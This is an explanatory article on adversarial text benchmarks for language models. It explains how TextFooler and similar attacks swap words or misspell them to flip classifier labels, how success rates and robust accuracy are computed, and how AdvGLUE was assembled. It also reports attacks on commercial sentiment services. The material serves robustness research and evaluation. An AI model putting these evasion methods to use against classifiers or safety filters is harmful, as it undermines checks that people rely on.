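# Adversarial text benchmarks for language models: what TextFooler, AdvGLUE and similar tests measure, and how their scores can mislead

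## Adversarial text and the scores used to report it

Adversarial text benchmarks test whether a language model keeps giving the right answer after someone deliberately alters its input. A researcher takes a text that the model handles correctly, such as a hostile film review that it labels negative, changes a few words, and checks whether the label flips even though a human reader would still call the review hostile. The score measures how often the label flips. Researchers use these scores to compare models, to test defences, and as evidence in the debate about how far good results on ordinary tests reflect an understanding of language.

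### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model answers wrongly although the right answer has not changed. The term comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a disturbance too faint for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a photograph. They computed the disturbance by searching for the pixel changes that most increased the network's error. On handwritten digits, computed disturbances reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined the alteration as both small and "intentionally worst-case".

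The deliberate search matters because random testing misses rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have roughly a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary searching for it may find it quickly. They also note that the definition varies, since researchers often require that the model answered the original input correctly, but some count any change of answer.

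An attacker can alter an image invisibly because pixel values are continuous, so each can shift by an amount too small to see. In text, a word either changes or stays the same, and anyone who compares the two versions will see the difference. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add that one edit can reverse what a text says, whereas altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Deleting a "not", for example, changes the sentiment of a sentence.

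So "small" needs another meaning when the input is text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four kinds of constraint that an altered text must satisfy. They illustrated them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Scrambled spellings such as "5umm3r's" change too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but may break the fourth constraint, that readers should not suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone uploading a pirated PDF can leave visible edits because readers know the file is pirated.

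An edit that meets all four can still change a model's prediction. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

A label-preserving edit leaves the task's correct answer unchanged. A meaning-preserving edit meets a stricter requirement, since the text must still mean the same thing. Changing "a dull film" to "a terrible film" preserves the label in a sentiment test but changes the meaning, because "dull" and "terrible" are different criticisms.

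### The tasks and the models

Most of this research uses classification tasks, in which the model picks one label from a short list. In sentiment analysis, it labels a review as positive or negative, usually a film review from IMDB or a business review from Yelp. In news classification, it assigns an article to a topic such as sports or business. In entailment, also called natural language inference, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that swaps words until a model's answer changes, and tested it on seven datasets, most of them for these tasks. Average text length ranged from 8 words in one entailment dataset to 885 in a dataset of news articles, and a longer text gives an attacker more words to try.

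Several of the tasks also belong to GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine English tasks under one average score, with a public leaderboard and, for some tasks, answers that they kept private. Five of the nine recur in adversarial testing:

- SST-2: is this sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
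- MNLI: does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? The first sentences come from ten sources, including fiction and transcribed speech.
- RTE: does one sentence entail another, yes or no? The material comes from news and Wikipedia.
- QNLI: does this sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to this question?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, altered items from these five tasks to make the test set known as AdvGLUE.

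The early results come from models that work quite differently from present-day chatbots. Researchers adapt BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to one task at a time by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples until it returns a probability for each label. Jin and colleagues attacked the version with 110 million parameters and fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset. A chatbot instead receives the task in a written prompt, usually without any training on that dataset, and replies in words that evaluators must convert into a label.

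Prompting adds sources of variation that a fine-tuned classifier does not have. The 2026 benchmark *JevAdvBench* cites evidence that format changes can shift a language model's accuracy even when they keep the meaning. Open-ended replies are also harder to score because they have no answer key. For attacks on generated text, *RL-ATTACK* (2026) replaces "correct" with "safe" and reports the share of responses that a second model, acting as a guard, still classifies as safe. This share measures something different from accuracy on film reviews, even when both have the same name.

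### What the attacker can see

An attack on text is a search that needs feedback from the target model, the model under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can read its parameters and compute gradients, which indicate how the output would change if each part of the input shifted slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the replies. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) divides black-box attacks into those where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores and those where the attacker sees only its decision.

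That last division makes a large practical difference. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative, and its confidence drops to 80% when the attacker deletes the word "dreary". The label is still "negative", but the attacker now knows that "dreary" matters and can look for a substitute. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell this from the query, because the label is the same both times. Jin and colleagues assumed access to confidence scores but not gradients. More recent work often assumes less access. *LBA* (2026) describes an attack that uses only labels and a limited number of queries, and applies it to three large language models as well as to older classifiers.

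There are two ways to turn attacks into a benchmark. One is to run the attack afresh on each model, so that each is tested on different texts, aimed at its own weak points. This takes hundreds or thousands of queries per item. The other is to make a fixed set of altered texts once and give it unchanged to every model. Wang and colleagues made much of AdvGLUE by attacking surrogate models, which serve only to produce adversarial examples for use on other models. A fixed set takes less compute, but its difficulty for a new model depends on transfer, meaning whether texts that fooled the surrogates also fool the new model.

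### The basic scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items that a model answers correctly. Robust accuracy, or after-attack accuracy, is the share of all test items that the model still answers correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack changes to incorrect ones.

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 test items correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then makes 720 of those 900 answers wrong, the attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The model still gets 180 of the 1,000 items right, so its robust accuracy is 18%. The 100 items it originally missed count as wrong in both accuracy figures.

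The three figures are tied together. Write N for the number of items, C for the number answered correctly before the attack, and F for the number flipped. Robust accuracy is (C − F)/N, which equals C/N × (1 − F/C). Hence:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The same rule holds for published figures. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut one network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%, which implies a success rate of 99.7%, the same rate they give.

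It follows that neither the success rate nor robust accuracy is enough alone, as three invented models show:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Answers flipped per 1,000 items | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 720 | 18% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 480 | 12% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 420 | 18% |

A and B lose the same proportion of their correct answers, but A is left with 50% more correct answers than B. C starts with fewer correct answers than A and loses fewer, so the two end with the same number.

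Papers also define attack success rate differently. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of flipped answers by all test items, including those the model got wrong before the attack. By that definition, the attack on model A succeeds 72% of the time, and accuracy under attack is clean accuracy minus the success rate, rather than clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. Some evaluations count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works, which also changes the figure.

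Two further measures are the share of words an attack changed and the number of times it queried the model. TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words in those IMDB reviews, but 22% when Jin and colleagues used it to attack BERT on short news items. It queried BERT about 60 times per item on the shortest entailment texts and about 4,400 times on the longest articles. Papers on defences, such as *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), treat a high query count as a sign that a model is harder to attack.

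Many studies also report a similarity score for the original and altered texts. They use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors. A value near 1 means the encoder represents the texts similarly, but people may still think the texts differ in meaning.

### Why a measured score is an upper limit

The ideal measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly under every permitted rewording. Nobody can check this directly because there are too many rewordings to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed at most eight substitutes per word and calculated that the median IMDB review then has 10^31 possible versions. Their search kept 60 candidates at a time and ran for 40 rounds, so it examined a few thousand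 versions.

As long as the altered texts are valid, robust accuracy measured by a search is never lower than worst-case accuracy, but it can be higher. An item is not robust if the search finds a rewording that the model gets wrong, but if the search finds none, one may still exist among the versions it never tried.

A better search can lower measured accuracy even when the model stays the same. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) changed how a standard greedy search ranks and replaces words. In one comparison, this reduced the target model's measured accuracy from 6.6% to 2.7% and the average number of queries from 827 to 471. If both searches obeyed the same constraints, the first had missed some of the model's failures. The search budget also affects the score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports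 that a defence looked much more effective against a small search than against a larger one.

Jia and colleagues also computed a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, whereas an ordinary attack gives only an upper limit. Their method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the vectors of all the permitted substitutes for each word and passes the boxes through the network. If every output the boxes allow gives the correct label, no combination of substitutes can fool the model on that item. The boxes are larger than they need to be, so an item can fail this check even if no combination would fool the model, and the share of items that pass is therefore a lower limit. For one network, trained on randomly reworded reviews, the search gave 35.2% and the certificate 0.3%, so its worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere between them. For a network trained to pass the check, the two figures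 were 75.0% and 74.2%, but this training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study such certificates for Mamba and related designs that read very long inputs.

The score depends heavily on the condition that the altered texts are valid. Jin and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, a model that changes its answer is correct, but the score counts the change as a failure. If half of the 720 flips in the 1,000-item example were of this sort, only 360 would be model errors, and the upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy would rise from 18% to 54%.

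Researchers disagree about how to interpret adversarial scores. Some take low robust accuracy as evidence that models rely on fragile cues and lack the kind of understanding that would survive a change of synonym. Others reply that the scores understate robustness because many of the counted failures are invalid. *DecisionRobust* (2026) checked whether the right answer had stayed the same and threw out many apparently successful attacks. A third group worries that the scores overstate robustness because a weak search or an old test set misses failures. Both problems can affect the same benchmark, with invalid texts lowering its score and missed failures raising it. The remaining objection is that hardly any real attackers search for synonyms. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic edits to a single text barely affect Jev, a recent decision model. The benchmark's tests concern an attacker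 who writes the description of the situation on which the model must decide.

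## The case that small word changes expose fragile models

A review that calls an ending "awful" is just as clearly hostile if it says "dreadful" instead. If a classifier gets the first version right and the second wrong, its correct answer depended on something about the word "awful" other than its meaning. Jin and colleagues built TextFooler to find such cases automatically, and it found one for most of the texts they tried.

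Small word changes can show that a model is fragile if the search finds failures that an ordinary test set misses and the edits don't change the correct label. A few bad substitutions do little to weaken this argument, as long as enough of the altered texts keep their correct label. Nobody has to carry out the attack in real life, because the altered texts are used to diagnose the model's weaknesses.

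Jin and colleagues required an altered text to keep its meaning, read as natural English and get the same label from people as the original. They thought earlier attacks, which misspelled words, deleted them or inserted phrases, produced unnatural sentences. They also noted that almost nobody had yet attacked BERT on text classification, where it seemed more robust than older networks.

### How TextFooler works

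TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by how much the target model relies on each one. It deletes a word, queries the model again, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Call the text X, the correct label Y, and the text without the word w "X∖w". If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the word's score is:

score(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X∖w)

If the deletion changes the answer to some other label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in Z's probability:

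score(w) = [P(Y | X) − P(Y | X∖w)] + [P(Z | X∖w) − P(Z | X)]

With only two labels, the extra term never changes the ranking, because a deletion that flips the answer must push Y below 50% and so already lowers Y more than any deletion that doesn't. With three or more labels, the term can change the ranking. Suppose Y starts at 90% and two other labels start at 5% each. Deleting one word leaves Y at 36% and the others at 32% each, so the answer stays the same and the score is 0.54. Deleting another word leaves Y at 40% but raises one of the other labels, Z, to 45%, which flips the answer. Y falls by only 0.50, but the extra term adds 0.40, so this word scores 0.90 and ranks above the first.

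TextFooler then drops stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. It works through the remaining words from the highest score down, and for each word it does the following:

1. It takes the 50 nearest words in an embedding, a table that gives every word a vector.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
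3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, compares the result with the earlier text using a sentence encoder, and discards versions below a minimum similarity.
4. It queries the target model with each surviving version. If any of them changes the answer, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops.
5. If none does, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

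The attack fails if the words run out first.

The choice of embedding in step 1 matters a good deal because words that appear in similar contexts usually get similar vectors, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an embedding in which the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better", a swap that would reverse a review. Jin and colleagues therefore used "counter-fitted" vectors, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original word and its replacement, although *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives the minimum as 0.5 in the version used there.

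Step 3 is ambiguous. In the paper's pseudocode, TextFooler compares each new version with the text from just before that replacement, but in the written description it compares each new version with the original. Under the pseudocode's rule, the text can drift, because ten replacements that each stay close to the previous version may together move it some way from the original.

### A worked example

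Take the review "A tedious comedy, and the ending is awful." All the probabilities, similarities and candidate words below are invented for illustration. The model starts out 96% confident that the review is negative. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, and after it drops the stop words, four remain:

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 41% | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
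| tedious | 78% | 0.18 |
| comedy | 93% | 0.03 |
| ending | 95% | 0.01 |

So TextFooler starts with "awful". Suppose the candidate replacements from the embedding are "terrible", "dreadful", "frightful", "awfully" and "scary". The part-of-speech filter removes "awfully", an adverb, and the sentence encoder rules out "scary". The model's confidence in "negative" is 95% with "terrible", 88% with "dreadful" and 71% with "frightful". None of these changes the answer, so TextFooler keeps "frightful" and moves on to "tedious".

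Three candidates pass the filters this time. The model's confidence in "negative" is 69% with "boring", 46% with "laborious" and 38% with "painstaking", so the last two flip the answer to "positive". "Painstaking" lowers confidence the most, but the encoder scores the "laborious" version as closer to the original (0.91 against 0.86), so TextFooler returns "A laborious comedy, and the ending is frightful." It has changed two of eight words and queried the model 15 times: once for the original, eight times for the deletions and six times for the candidates.

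The search is greedy, which means it never reconsiders a choice. "Frightful" stays in the review even if "laborious" alone would have been enough. TextFooler can therefore change a larger share of the words than necessary.

### The results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table gives their BERT results for three review datasets and for SNLI, an entailment dataset built from image captions. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB and Yelp contain whole reviews. The success rates can be calculated from the two accuracy columns.

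| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 | 20 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 215 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 | 152 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 | 8 |

This is about three words in an MR sentence, one or two in an SNLI sentence, 13 in an IMDB review and 21 in a Yelp review. Sometimes a single word is enough. In *TextAttack*, which presents a software library that reimplements published attacks, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show a BERT classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence. Examples like this are the best evidence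 of fragility, because it is hard to see how the edit could have changed the right answer.

BERT's large lead over older networks in ordinary accuracy did not carry over to every task under attack. BERT held up better on reviews. On IMDB, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a convolutional network to 0.0% and that of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, to 0.3%, using about half as many queries as it needed against BERT. On SNLI, BERT lost this advantage and ended at 4.0%, between two older entailment models at 3.5% and 5.1%.

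These percentages don't predict how current models would do, because BERT works so differently from them. But the results did show that a classifier can label 97% of unseen Yelp reviews correctly and still mislabel some close rewording of nearly every one. How much that matters depends on how many of the rewordings are fair, which is the subject of the human check below.

### Which words matter

Jin and colleagues suspected that BERT's answers depend on a few influential words, and they cite earlier work by Niven and Kao that found BERT exploiting statistical cues. To test whether ranking words by influence mattered, they picked words at random instead, keeping the replacement procedure and the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% when words were ranked, to 80.8% compared with 12.5% on news articles, and to 59.2% compared with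 4.0% on SNLI.

Other attacks show much the same gap. TextBugger relies heavily on misspellings. The version with access to the model's gradients fooled an LSTM on 86.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 6.9% of the words. When Li and colleagues altered 10% of the words at random, they fooled the same network 0.8% of the time. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary. It cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Replacing 22% of the words with random synonyms left accuracy at 45.4%.

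One result in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) fits less well with the idea that only a few key words carry a model's decision. The attack used BERT itself to propose substitutes. On the entailment dataset MNLI, it reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, but accuracy still fell to 20.2% when it replaced words in random order and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. If only a few words mattered, starting with the others should have reduced accuracy much less. Perhaps a sentence of about 11 words has few unimportant ones. The substitutes may also have contributed, since some are antonyms or unrelated words, according to the paper, and a wrong word anywhere can change whether one sentence follows from another.

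The ablations are good evidence that BERT's answers depend heavily on a few words. That isn't a fault in itself, because "awful" is most of what makes the invented review above negative, and a person skimming it would rely on the same word. The model is at fault if it stops classifying the review as negative when a synonym replaces "awful", and only the replacement step tests for that.

The random-word results also help explain how a model can have both high test scores and low robust accuracy. BERT would usually still label a text correctly if the writer had happened to choose different synonyms, but TextFooler searches for the rewordings that make it fail.

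### Transfer to other models

Jin and colleagues also tested each model on altered texts that had fooled another model. On IMDB, these texts barely lowered BERT's accuracy, which was 90.9% on unaltered reviews, 90.2% on reviews that had fooled the convolutional network and 87.9% on those that had fooled the LSTM. The two older networks correctly classified about 85% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. The altered texts fooled other models more often on SNLI, where models correctly classified between 49% and 68% of the texts that had fooled a different model.

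Altered texts from two later attacks also transferred better on entailment than on reviews. Li and colleagues found this for BERT-Attack, and Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) found it for the attack known as SememePSO, which they introduced in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. When Zang's team gave an LSTM the texts that had fooled BERT, it classified 78.4% of the IMDB reviews correctly but only 46.9% of the SNLI texts.

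Altered reviews that fool one classifier usually don't fool another. This weak transfer supports the fragility argument in one respect, because it suggests that the reviews still carry their original sentiment. But it also makes the failures look specific to one trained network. If all these models lacked the same knowledge about synonyms, a review that fooled one should fool the others more often.

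Transfer may be stronger on entailment because the models share a weakness, or because the edits changed the right answer, in which case several models would be marked wrong for answering correctly. Jin and colleagues themselves describe an edit that changed the right answer, the swap of "kid" for "girl". The transfer figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Training on the altered texts

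Adding altered texts to the training data makes BERT more robust, but the model still fails on most texts under attack, which suggests that the failures don't come from a simple gap in the data. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on its own training texts, added the successful alterations with their original labels, and trained the model again. The retrained model's accuracy under a new attack was 18.7% on MR, up from 11.5%, and 8.3% on SNLI, up from 4.0%. The attack also had to change 21.0% of the words in MR sentences, up from 16.7%.

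Other researchers had mixed results. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, added 1,000 altered reviews to an LSTM's training set. The network learned to classify those reviews almost perfectly but was no harder to attack on new ones. Training on texts altered by BERT-Attack helped more. It raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI under that attack from 7.9% to 23.1%, and Li and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered text fell by only half a point.

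Heavier adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy much more. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM for 20 rounds on TextFooler's output, using 3,000 sentences from SST-2. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, while its clean accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 61.9%. It also became more resistant to some other attacks, but less resistant to two. A model can apparently learn to withstand the patterns of one attack without becoming much better at handling synonyms in general, so a higher TextFooler score after such training is weak evidence that the underlying problem has gone.

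The quality of the added texts also seems to matter. When Zang and colleagues retrained an LSTM on 692 altered sentences, their attack's success rate fell by 2.9 points. When they instead hand-picked 692 sentences whose labels were still correct after the edit, it fell by 4.3 points. Both drops are small against a starting rate of 93.8%, but a larger drop with the hand-picked sentences would be expected if mislabelled examples had made the training less effective.

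### The human check

The case depends on whether people still give the altered texts their original labels. Jin and colleagues tested this with 100 texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. For each task, two native English speakers labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts without being told which was which.

Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also rated each altered sentence as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), averaging 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. On a five-point scale for grammar, they rated the altered texts about 0.2 points below the originals on both tasks.

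Disagreements over labels can explain only a small part of BERT's drop in accuracy. If every disagreement marked an invalid edit and BERT were credited with a correct answer on each, it would recover 15% of its 85.4-point drop on SNLI, raising its robust accuracy from 4.0% to about 17%. On MR, it would recover 8% of a 74.5-point drop, for a robust accuracy of about 17.5%. Both figures are still far below its accuracy on the unaltered texts.

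The MR estimate is uncertain because the judges saw texts that TextFooler had made to fool the LSTM, not BERT. BERT was harder to fool and needed more changes per sentence, so the texts altered to fool it may have been worse. With only 100 texts per task, chance could also move the agreement figures by five to seven points either way.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, checked TextFooler's output against BERT on three sentiment datasets. Their annotators identified the intended sentiment for 79% to 83% of the altered texts, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals. Even if 21% of the flips on the MR dataset were invalid, BERT's robust accuracy would be only about 27%, compared with 86% before the attack. This strongly supports the narrow claim that BERT often changes its answer when the right label has stayed the same, but it is weaker support for the claim that the altered texts mean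 the same thing as the originals.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge three kinds of error. TextFooler sometimes picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" becomes "One man testify the ransom money to the other". It also makes grammatical mistakes, such as turning "is biking" into "is motorcycle". And some swaps, such as between "kid" and "girl", are harmless in a review but change the right answer in an entailment task.

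The wrong-sense errors occur because the embedding has one vector for each spelling, so the neighbours of "shows" are the same whatever the word means in the sentence. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", presumably by way of "spitting image". In the paper's tests on SNLI, TextFooler increased grammatical errors by 9.7%, compared with 1.9% for the paper's own attack, which takes the surrounding words into account.

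### Other word-substitution attacks

TextFooler belongs to a family of attacks that differ mainly in where they get their substitutes, how they search, and what they forbid. Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks along these lines and found that many share components. Six of the best known appear here beside TextFooler:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Search method | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
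| GeneticAttack (2018) | 8 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding | Genetic algorithm | Maximum distance between words; a language model checks fit; at most 20–25% of words changed |
| TextBugger (2018) | Four kinds of misspelling, plus the 5 nearest words in an ordinary embedding | Greedy: important sentences first, then important words | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |
| PWWS (2019) | Dictionary synonyms from WordNet; names of the same type | Greedy: by word importance and effect of the best substitute | No similarity threshold |
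| TextFooler (2019) | 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding | Greedy: by word importance | Word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity |
| SememePSO (2019) | Words with matching meaning labels in the HowNet database | Particle swarm | Same part of speech; at most 25% of words changed |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's predictions with the original word visible | Greedy: by word importance | Sentence similarity; limit on words changed; antonym filter for sentiment tasks |
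| BAE (2020) | BERT's top 50 predictions for a hidden word | Greedy: by word importance | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8; same part of speech for replacements |

BERT-Attack and BAE were a response to TextFooler's wrong-sense errors. Both use BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words, so its suggestions suit the surrounding sentence. But a word that fits a sentence can still reverse its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well fill the gap in "the food was ___" with "bad" when the original was "good". BERT-Attack tries to reduce this risk by leaving the original word in the sentence while BERT makes its predictions. BAE hides the word and relies on the sentence encoder to filter out substitutes that change the meaning. BAE can also insert new words while keeping all the original ones.

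PWWS and SememePSO find substitute words in reference works compiled by people. PWWS uses WordNet, which lists synonyms but has none for many words. SememePSO uses HowNet, which labels each sense of a word with basic units of meaning called sememes, and treats words with the same labels as interchangeable. This gives it 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with about three from WordNet, but the labels are so broad that "cheese" counts as a substitute for "pie". PWWS also replaces names. In a news article, it can replace a place name with the one that appears most often in articles on other topics, which may alter legitimate evidence about the article's topic.

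Most of these attacks search greedily, as TextFooler does. GeneticAttack instead keeps 60 altered versions of a text at once. In each of up to 20 rounds, it favours the versions that most raise the probability of the wrong label, combines pairs of them by taking each word from one or the other, and makes a further random substitution. On IMDB, Alzantot and colleagues fooled an LSTM 97% of the time this way, compared with 52% for a greedy search that used the same substitution step. SememePSO also keeps 60 versions, but it changes each one by copying words from that version's own best earlier form and from the best version found so far across all 60.

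Broad searches take a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues timed the attacks on IMDB reviews at about 16 seconds per review for BERT-Attack, 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for GeneticAttack. BERT-Attack also left BERT with slightly lower accuracy than TextFooler did, 11.4% against 13.6%, while changing fewer words and making fewer than half as many queries. GeneticAttack left it at 45.7%, although that figure comes from only 50 reviews.

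TextBugger is the best evidence that the problem extended to products in use at the time. Li and colleagues tested it on commercial sentiment services, using only the scores the services returned. On IMDB reviews it succeeded every time against Microsoft's and Amazon's services, 97.1% of the time against IBM's and 70.1% against Google's. Much of its power came from misspellings. Classifiers of that period often had a fixed vocabulary, so they processed "fo0lish" as an unknown word and lost its negative meaning. This is a different weakness from mishandling synonyms, and the companies told the researchers they would fix it.

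The candidate list can affect the score as much as the search does. Zang and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2 with different combinations of candidate lists and searches. With candidates from an embedding and a greedy search, the success rate was 56.2%. Changing only the search, to particle swarm, raised it to 74.4%, and changing only the candidates, to HowNet's, raised it to 74.8%. Changing both raised it to 91.2%.

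An attack's success rate can also rise because its texts get worse. In the same study, loosening GeneticAttack's limits on how far replacement words could be from the originals, and how well they had to fit the context, raised its success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 66.2% to 83.5%. But the share of successful texts that kept their label, according to human annotators, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 49 valid successes per 100 attempts before the change and 47 after it, so the entire gain against BERT came from invalid texts. Against an LSTM, the same calculation gives an increase from 44 to 54, so looser limits do sometimes uncover more real failures.

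Researchers still use TextFooler's 2019 figures for comparison. *RL-ATTACK* reports that its trained attacker reduces BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 2.0% with about 13 queries per text, compared with 4.0% and 60 queries for TextFooler. The newer attack has no explicit grammar constraint, and one of its successful changes replaced the full stop at the end of a sentence with the letter "g".

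## The case for a fixed test set checked by people

Success rates from attacks run anew on each model are hard to compare because they depend on the attack's settings and on how many of its altered texts are valid. Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE to address both problems. They ran various attacks in advance, paid people to check much of the output, and gave every model the same test items.

Wang and colleagues complained that each team working on robustness chose its own test. Some developers of robust training methods tested their models on sentences that people had written to trick models, while others used automatic attacks, so nobody could say whose model was more robust. Software libraries such as TextAttack made it easy to run many attacks but couldn't guarantee the quality of the altered texts. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Zang's team that as few as 65.5% of an attack's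 texts that fooled the model kept their original label. Test sets written by people have better labels, but they are expensive and each covers only a few kinds of difficulty.

The demand for reliable labels came from a wider debate about language benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that a test item is unusable if its label is careless, if the task has no clear answer for it, or if sensible readers disagree about it. One of their examples is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Altered texts need even more checking than ordinary ones because the alteration may have changed the answer. Wang and colleagues also wanted a robustness benchmark to cover many kinds of alteration and to expose weaknesses that different models share. To meet the second requirement, they kept only items that fool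 several models, a kind of selection that Bowman and Dahl had criticised in their paper.

### Where the items come from

Wang and colleagues started with GLUE's public development sets for SST-2, QQP, MNLI, RTE and QNLI. They used all 872 sentences from SST-2 and all 277 pairs from RTE, and sampled 1,000 examples from each of the three larger sets. They then drew on 14 sources of altered or difficult text.

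Five of these change individual words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, TextBugger and CompAttack. CompAttack is the team's own white-box attack, which combines misspellings with several kinds of word substitution.

Another five work on whole sentences. SCPN paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical structure. T3 uses the target model's gradients to alter a vector that represents the sentence, then generates new text from the altered vector. AdvFever applies 23 hand-written rewriting rules. The remaining two add distractions. One inserts random web addresses and user names, and the other appends empty statements such as "and true is true".

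The last four sources consist of examples that people wrote, either one by one or as templates:

- CheckList tests negation and the order of events, for instance with a review that calls a film perfect but adds "I used to think it was annoying".
- StressTest asks for numerical reasoning. If Anne's doubled speed would let a couple clean their house in 3 hours, does it follow that they could do it in less than 6?
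- AdvSQuAD pairs a question with a sentence that resembles an answer. The question might ask for the date of the Super Bowl, and the sentence gives the date of the "Champ Bowl".
- ANLI, short for Adversarial NLI, contains entailment questions that people wrote to fool a model.

The finished test set has 4,978 items:

| Type | Source | Items | Filtered and checked for AdvGLUE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | TextBugger | 933 | Yes |
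| Substitutes from a knowledge base | SememePSO | 496 | Yes |
| Substitutes from an embedding | TextFooler | 431 | Yes |
| Combined word changes | CompAttack | 362 | Yes |
| Substitutes that fit the context | BERT-Attack | 324 | Yes |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 | Yes |
| Added distractions | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 | No |
| Negation and order of events | CheckList | 303 | No |
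| Numerical reasoning | StressTest | 194 | No |
| Questions written to fool a model | ANLI | 193 | No |
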